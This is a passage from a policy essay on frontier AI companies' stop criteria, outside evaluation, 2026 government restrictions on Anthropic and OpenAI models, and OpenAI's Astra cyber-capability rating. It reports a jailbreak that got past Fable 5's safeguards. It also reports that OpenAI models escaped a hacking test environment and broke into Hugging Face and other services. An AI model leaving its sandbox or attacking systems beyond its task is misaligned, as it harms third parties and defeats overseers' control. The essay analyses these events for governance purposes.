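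That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and changed its policy openly. There is also some merit in admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep a promise under strong competition, rather than breaking the promise in a crisis. But a commitment to pause is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped its commitment as that time approached.

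Anthropic has also changed the policy often, issuing five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its August Risk Report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The company has to publish each version, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no time to object. A rule written in advance restrains a company only if the company can't easily rewrite it after seeing evaluation results, though some of these changes may well have improved the thresholds.

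Anthropic may bring back a promise about speed in another form. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap proposes a policy on how fast AI development should go, alongside the safeguards for individual models.

### Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

When Meta revised its framework in April 2026, it made the trigger easier to meet. In the February 2025 version, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a company could deny whenever another tool offered similar help. Now it is usually enough that the model could "substantially contribute" to one.

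But Meta also softened its instructions for models that reach a risk threshold. At the Critical threshold, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the High threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta replaced the label "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", but its policy changed less than the new label implies. In the old version, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the Critical threshold and it couldn't reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence no longer mentions stopping, but another passage still allows Meta to continue only after it has finished its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta would therefore still have to stop if the safeguards didn't work. The biggest change is to the default, because engineers who would have needed a reason to continue under the old label may now start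 by looking for mitigations.

Meta promises to justify changes to the framework, as recorded in the change log. In the log for April 2026, Meta describes this change clearly but doesn't give a reason for it.

Meta publishes more numbers than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Besides the 75% threshold for simple hacking exercises, it gives an example of a standard for safeguards against biological misuse, based on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to three in five of the attacks. Meta may set higher minimums for more capable models, and it wants other evidence as well, but 40% is still low because a single useful answer could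 be enough to help someone develop a weapon.

For loss of control, Meta's example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. These limits apply once a model can do software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, or can carry out a malicious task alongside the one its user asked for without leaving any visible sign of it.

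### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the first level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. That baseline is fixed, so a rival's release can't make Google's next model look safer. Applying the threshold still requires judging what counts as severe.

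The 2025 revision also extended Google DeepMind's reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the company's advanced capability levels for AI research. This closes a gap, because a model that automates AI research could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

Under Amazon's policy, developers are to apply appropriate safeguards when a model crosses one of the company's thresholds, and Amazon won't deploy the model without them. But METR doesn't count Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development, so Amazon could keep training a model that it considers too dangerous to release.

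This approach makes some sense for weapons and cyberattacks, where the main danger comes from outside users and the company can build safeguards while training continues. Even there, a more capable model is more valuable to steal. The approach makes less sense for automated AI research, which Amazon's policy also covers, because the company itself would be the most likely user.

### When a promise depends on competitors

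OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards only if another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents this provision as a response to changes among the leading AI developers.

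The last condition matters most because it requires each company to remain more protective than the other, so neither can use the other's standards as an excuse to fall below them. Without it, two companies could take turns lowering their standards. Even with this condition, both could lower their standards towards those of a careless third company, and someone has to decide which of two very different sets of safeguards is more protective.

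The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once a dangerous model is freely available, a second one adds less risk than the first did, so the clause could allow the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned of. OpenAI's clause could also shorten a halt in development, because the company could meet weaker requirements sooner.

OpenAI takes the usual approach of starting with a requirement that it may relax because of a competitor. Anthropic's current promise to delay applies only if there is evidence about its competitors. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI's requirement stays in force, but Anthropic's promise doesn't take effect. Anthropic does have one rule under which a competitor can lead the company to strengthen its protections. GovAI reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits it to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective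 and cost about the same.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do much less good if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta's policy has no such clause, but competitors' releases can still affect its test results. In Meta's uplift studies, the comparison group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet, so a new Meta model will appear to add less if a rival has already released a helpful one.

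None of these exceptions appears in the Seoul commitments, which all four companies or their parents signed. A company could argue that the commitments let it revise its approach if it explains why, as Anthropic did. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks is much weaker if a company can treat those risks as tolerable because a competitor is reckless.

### What outside reviewers found

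METR checked the twelve policies for nine common elements and quoted the passages that contain them. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

| Conditions in the policy, December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Halt deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Halt deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
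| Halt development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Only six of the twelve companies had both kinds of condition, and two of them, Anthropic and Meta, have since rewritten theirs. METR's count is also generous by design, because it records only whether a policy contains a condition, not how clear the condition is or how likely the company is to act on it.

Stelling and colleagues, at the French non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure quality by scoring the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement the researchers want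 just by adopting one another's practices.

The review using SaferAI's criteria also found that almost no company specified capability thresholds for pausing development. METR counted eight policies with conditions for a halt, but its review asked a different question. METR can count "We will halt if our safeguards are insufficient" as a condition. The same statement earns little credit under SaferAI's criteria because it doesn't specify the level of ability at which the company would halt or how good the safeguards would have to be.

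The scores depend on how the reviewers weighted the criteria, and a written policy is imperfect evidence of what a company does. A company with a vague policy and cautious managers may be safer than one with a precise policy and careless managers. However, outsiders can read only the policy, and a company's managers change over time.

### Guidance on halting

METR proposed a fuller promise in 2023, when it introduced the responsible scaling policy. Such a policy should identify the abilities that a developer's current protections can't handle, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable. METR wanted developers to be ready to pause until their protections improved, and to handle any dangerous model they already had with enough caution. That caution is needed even during a pause, because stopping training doesn't make an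 existing model safer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more explicit about systems in use. In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment "in a safe manner" if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and to resume only when they can manage the risks sufficiently. It also wants organisations to have working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or effects don't match its intended use, and to make sure the people responsible understand their role.

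This guidance applies to every kind of AI system, so it can't supply thresholds for frontier models. Under it, actual harm can trigger a stop, whatever the model scored in tests, and the organisation has to be able to carry out the stop. The companies' frameworks mostly omit both provisions, but an AI company could adopt them without waiting for better tests.

### Is there a number for shutting down a released model?

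None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta contains a numerical trigger for shutting down a model already in public use. METR's nine common elements include conditions for halting plans to deploy or develop a model, but none for withdrawing one after release. Any other company that has published a numerical shutdown trigger is a rare exception.

xAI comes closest in its 2025 framework. It provides for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. The action is the right one, but the trigger is a judgement. The company's numerical limits are conditions for deployment.

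After release, the companies mostly promise further review. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review the safeguards. It can also ask its advisory group to work faster. Meta keeps an incident response programme and will update its published report if a model is involved in a major incident. Anthropic has deadlines for publishing its risk analysis, such as 30 days after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. None of these steps requires a company to withdraw a model, though any of them could lead it to do so.

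Companies have good reasons not to shut down a widely used model automatically when it crosses a numerical threshold, but crossing one could still trigger a smaller step, such as a return to trusted access.

Meta already has figures that it could use this way. Suppose it releases a model that responds safely to 45% of the attacks on BioTIER, just above its example standard of 40%. A month later somebody publishes a better method of attack, and the figure falls to 30%. Meta's framework requires safeguards throughout a model's life, so the company would presumably try to repair them. The model would no longer meet the standard for release, but the framework doesn't require Meta to restrict it while repairing the safeguards.

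OpenAI has announced a stricter rule for its models in development, where a pause mostly affects the company itself. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing with tools, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

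## Who sets the criteria and who can order a stop

OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes it fairly clear who should act when an alarm goes off during training. Bigger decisions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or can be released to the public, go through committees, executives and boards. In June 2026, the US government also made some of these decisions.

### Who decides inside a company

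Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff test a model and report on its abilities and safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and recommends whether to treat the model as having reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, then decides and can reject the recommendation. Proposed changes to the thresholds go through the same process. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the committee's members, who may have to make recommendations that leadership doesn't want.

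The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. It is hard to know how effective this power is in practice. When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. That dispute wasn't about a test result, but a director who wanted to block a major release would probably remember it.

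Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide jointly whether to go ahead. The officer could therefore refuse, at least in principle, although Anthropic has given the post to co-founders, who own part of the company. Before going ahead, the two had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no shares in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The board also had to approve any changes they proposed to the thresholds. Under the current policy, the board must approve any Risk Report that relies on the comparison with competitors' models.

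Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches an early-warning line, the response goes to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework doesn't specify which council has the final say, who could overrule it, or what the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, must see.

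All three companies could make it easier to stop a release than to approve one. For example, a company could let its safety committee delay a release by two weeks on its own authority, and require the chief executive to give the board written reasons for going ahead sooner. A mistaken delay would cost two weeks of sales. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a release can go ahead even when the committee is right to object.

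### The case for letting companies judge themselves

The objection to self-set criteria is that the company that decides whether a model is too dangerous also earns money by releasing it. Even if everyone acts in good faith, somebody has to set the threshold, choose which tests count and interpret unclear results, and commercial pressure can influence each choice. For instance, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1's score on a manipulation test was inconclusive, the model, the test and the threshold were all its own. Its reasons were fair, but a company in a hurry to release the model would also have had an incentive to accept them.

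Companies reply that they know their models best. Their staff work with a model for months before anyone else sees it, and they know which tests broke and which odd results turned out to be bugs. This is a good argument for having companies run most of the tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results, partly because they decide how much outsiders can learn. Knowing a model well also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear from it. Engineers at a chemical plant understand it much better than the neighbours do, but few people would let the engineers alone decide how close to a school to build it.

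### What outside evaluators get to see

The best-known outside evaluators are METR, a private non-profit; the UK AI Security Institute; and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. They can test unreleased models mostly because developers choose to give them access.

How much external evaluators can find out depends on what they are allowed to do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these factors into three levels of access.

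| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it prompts and read its answers and reasoning, with safety training and filters removed if they wish | The topics in its training data, its standing instructions, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
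| 2 | Also fine-tune it and see how likely it thought each possible next word was | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the result |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less. The UK institute and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 days, and no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model.

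Evaluators with only a few days mostly run tests they already have. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually have no time to design a test for the new model or to repeat one that failed because a tool crashed. Deeper access partly makes up for the lack of time. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, an evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities could calculate that rate almost immediately if the answer is short. This doesn't work for a long hacking task, because there are too many ways to succeed.

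Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator given a version of the model that refuses nothing could misuse it or have it stolen. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Longer tests take more staff time, and the model may change so much during a four-week test that the results don't apply to the version the company releases. Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, signing confidentiality agreements and closing evaluators' accounts when the work ends. They consider the second level of access clearly achievable today.

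Their third level of access suits a release that depends on what evaluators find, as it does under a stop criterion. If a company promises to stop when an outside test reaches a certain result, the test needs to be about as thorough as possible, but closed-model developers had not given outsiders the access this requires.

None of the three evaluators can block a release on its own authority. They can tell the developer what they found, brief officials, or publish a report, as far as their agreements allow. One argument for keeping it this way is that an evaluator with a veto would effectively be a regulator, and people would reasonably want its power to be set out in law and its decisions to be open to appeal. Another is that companies might share less with an organisation that could stop their products. But a company could give an evaluator's findings some force without a new law by promising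 in its own policy not to widen access until the evaluator has finished, or to delay for a fixed period after an unfavourable report.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees to answer their questions. If a company fires a safety researcher for giving an outside evaluator confidential information, it might argue that the researcher broke its rules. The researcher might reply that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

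Both could be right, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something the company had good reason to protect. An outsider couldn't judge whether the dismissal was fair without seeing what the researcher shared and what the rules allowed. Whether or not it was fair, the dismissal would give other employees a strong reason to keep quiet when they were unsure whether the evaluator may see a worrying result. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing with the evaluator in advance what staff may discuss and whom they should ask when in doubt.

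### Anthropic's models go offline

Until the summer of 2026, the US government's main role in releases was to test models that companies chose to share. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for vetting powerful models.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, ahead of any public launch, and can choose those partners together with officials. The White House specified that this part of the order does not authorise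 a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private firms and the company's own teams had together spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

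At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals because it had never collected its customers' nationalities and had no reliable way to check them in real time, so it took the models offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

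The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

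If that is right, Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new here, and the episode is good evidence for the companies' claim to know their models best, since putting the finding in proportion took a comparison by a developer with many models available. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it badly wanted its product back. The government may also have had information it didn't share. Anthropic reported on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

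Anthropic obeyed but objected. It argued that a standard of recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Mythos 5 returns and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

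Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so the model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more. That order makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the models, since a short list of known American organisations is much easier to check than the general public.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and Altman called the restriction "bad news" and blamed a government request. Accounts of the government's role differ. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the users as entities vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS describes them as partners approved by the administration. If so, officials decided customer by customer who could use the models. OpenAI's own notice, quoted in Center for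 American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Sharing a list gives officials less control than waiting for them to approve each name, though OpenAI may have seen little difference after a rival's models had just gone offline.

OpenAI went along with the request but, as RANE reports, didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

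The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. With the Commerce Department's permission, Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result in its headline as a "fragile truce". On July 8, twelve days after the preview of GPT-5.6 began, Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch of the model.

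Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, it does so more than 99% of the time, and CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product worse for users. If weaker models could already do everything in the report, the fix added very little safety.

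The withdrawal may have done more good in other ways. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to have its own technical staff work with them. It was also creating a team to watch for reports of new jailbreaks around the clock. Some of this built on work that began before the directive, so the government was only partly responsible for these changes.

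### No published threshold

The government published no evaluation threshold for any of these decisions. It withdrew Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the 60 days for designing the vetting system had run out. The order makes the test for covered models classified, and the directive to Anthropic gave no details. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak.

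The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the vetting framework. But Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it released neither the document nor the measures that testers would use. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

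The June 12 directive is almost the reverse of a typical company policy in which parts of a stop criterion it includes. Of the six parts, it had a definite action, a responsible department and an immediate deadline, which most companies leave out, but no public test, metric or level. Anthropic therefore could not know beforehand what would get its models withdrawn, and the public could not tell whether the government would treat another company's model the same way.

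This uncertainty is why critics doubt that the system is voluntary. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argued in its commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order was really creating an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, usually on the other side of US politics, reached much the same conclusion in August. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

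The Center for American Progress is concerned that nobody can check the reasons for the withdrawal. It doesn't claim the decision was necessarily wrong, and it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so officials may have had other motives. Companies have a conflict of interest because they profit from a release, but a government can have one too, and it has far more power to act on it. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge them in court.

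Officials have a reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But neither risk explains why the procedure has to be secret too, since the government could publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions.

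The order allows up to 30 days for a review, but Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the clock starts, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out. The article recommends that the company be free to release its model if the government hasn't decided by the deadline. A developer's own decisions should follow the opposite default, with missing evidence delaying the next stage. A developer can speed up its own tests, but it can't make officials work faster, so an open-ended review would let them block a model without ever giving a reason. However, if the default is release, a badly understaffed testing agency would let through models it had never examined. A deadline that officials can extend once, with a published reason, might be a fair compromise.

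### Why companies want shared thresholds

A company that sets its own threshold has to consider what its rivals will do when it stops. Suppose two companies have similar models that may be dangerous. If one pauses alone for three months, it loses $3 billion of business to the other, whereas if both pause, each loses only $500 million. Both might prefer a joint pause to no pause, but neither wants to go first. Even after agreeing, each could gain by secretly continuing while the other pauses, so a shared threshold also needs a way to check compliance.

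In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how such an agreement could work. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development. It then notifies the others, who pause related work too. During the pause, researchers study the ability and develop protections against it. The developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

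Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The weakest relies on public pressure to make companies pause. In a stronger version, companies commit together in advance to pausing. In the third, a single auditor tests every company's models, and all the companies agree to pause if any model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett think the idea is promising but see antitrust law as a serious obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look a lot like a cartel. A legal duty would largely avoid that problem, and an independent auditor might at least let companies avoid sharing secrets with each other.

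False alarms matter more under a shared rule, because one failed test stops every company. If five companies each test one model, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A quick repeat test by someone other than the company that raised the alarm seems essential before the others have to stop for long.

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a narrower shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposes four scores: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. It might have scored high on the third, because it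 apparently involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's outline gives no formula for combining the scores, so it doesn't settle whether such a jailbreak is serious. The company promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, but the outline sets no score at which a developer must withdraw a model.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI began to argue for shared limits on development in September 2026. Altman talked with staff about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. In an interview described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), Altman urged the industry to put egos and competition aside. On September 21, as he prepared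 to address the United Nations, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* (Curi, 2026) placed the proposal in the context of talks between the United States and China.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported on December 1 that a later post by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI went further, proposing limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. A developer that reached one limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving to the next. The limits would rise as people became more capable themselves and more confident in the safeguards. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start, because most other safeguards are of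 little use if nobody can tell what the model is doing.

OpenAI's reason is the competitive problem. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said the pause put it at a disadvantage. If several companies followed the same rules, each would know better when its rivals also had to stop.

OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other tests, to tell when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute for almost any language model, and it doesn't saturate as exam scores do. OpenAI decided to publish how its own figures had changed over time so that others could use them for comparison.

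Two companies can compare their models' perplexities only if they use the same text and account for differences in how the models split it into fragments. A model that works in longer fragments has more to guess each time and may look worse than it is. More importantly, a model can become much better at hacking through practice on hacking tasks, or through better tools, while its perplexity barely changes. Companies could therefore use a perplexity threshold as an early warning to run more dangerous and expensive tests, but it would be a poor stopping criterion by itself.

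The proposal does not specify the first limit or what a company must do to pass the check. Those are the hardest parts to agree on, since any number will suit some companies better than others. A company with a strong model and weak monitoring would want a high limit, and one in the opposite position would want a low one.

Someone would also have to enforce the limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring an organisation modelled on the one that oversees US brokers and investment firms. The brokers' organisation can fine or expel members, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers to belong. An AI company that disliked a threshold could leave the AI body unless governments made membership compulsory or customers refused to buy from companies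 outside it. The three companies' rules also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies whose models anyone can download.

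## A threshold reached: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

On August 7, 2026, a few weeks before it proposed limits for the whole industry, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity, the level at which the company promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development. It released the model on September 3. The case is probably the best evidence so far of how a written threshold works when a company has to apply it to a product it wants to sell, although a security breach in July makes the case harder to interpret.

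### The July breach and the August finding

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its other models could hack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI had not named by mid-August. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The company later tested those safeguards and believes they would have prevented the breach.

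Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The company traced the behaviour back to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

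Astra took no part in the breach. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this conclusion the next day.

The two events led to overlapping restrictions. Several concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

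| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in its research clusters | The breach | One workload at a time, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The breach | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | The possible Critical rating | As each workload met the rules |
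| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future Astra | Apparently both | August 28 |

The two-week pause therefore seems to have been a response more to the breach than to the threshold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure, though it gives no dates. The company's other statements are less clear. Its August 18 post gave both the breach and the threshold as reasons for slowing down, and Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, since some applied only to Astra and other models with strong cyber abilities.

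### What Astra could do

A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI didn't fully trust this result because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

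Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Many of the benchmark's tasks are probably impossible, so the score likely understates Astra's ability. OpenAI also gave Astra 22 challenges based on software like that in its own systems, nearly all involving previously unknown flaws. Astra solved ten of them, and Sol solved one.

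The most persuasive evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and let it direct up to 64 copies of itself. They could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections and could run commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

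These trials closely resemble the first condition for Critical, but that condition requires "many" systems, and the trials involved only a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

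OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for a High rating. It chose the stricter rating, which was sensible, because tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. But outsiders can't check the decision against a number, because OpenAI didn't publish the score that would suggest High ability on any of the cyber tests. It did publish these scores for the biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology problems (Astra got about 56%).

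Stronger outside evidence came three months after the release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while Sol failed every run. Astra's results support the second condition for Critical, at least for one network.

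### The safeguards and the evidence for them

OpenAI wanted to protect against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The second danger also exists inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, initially limited internal access, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and required each Astra model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

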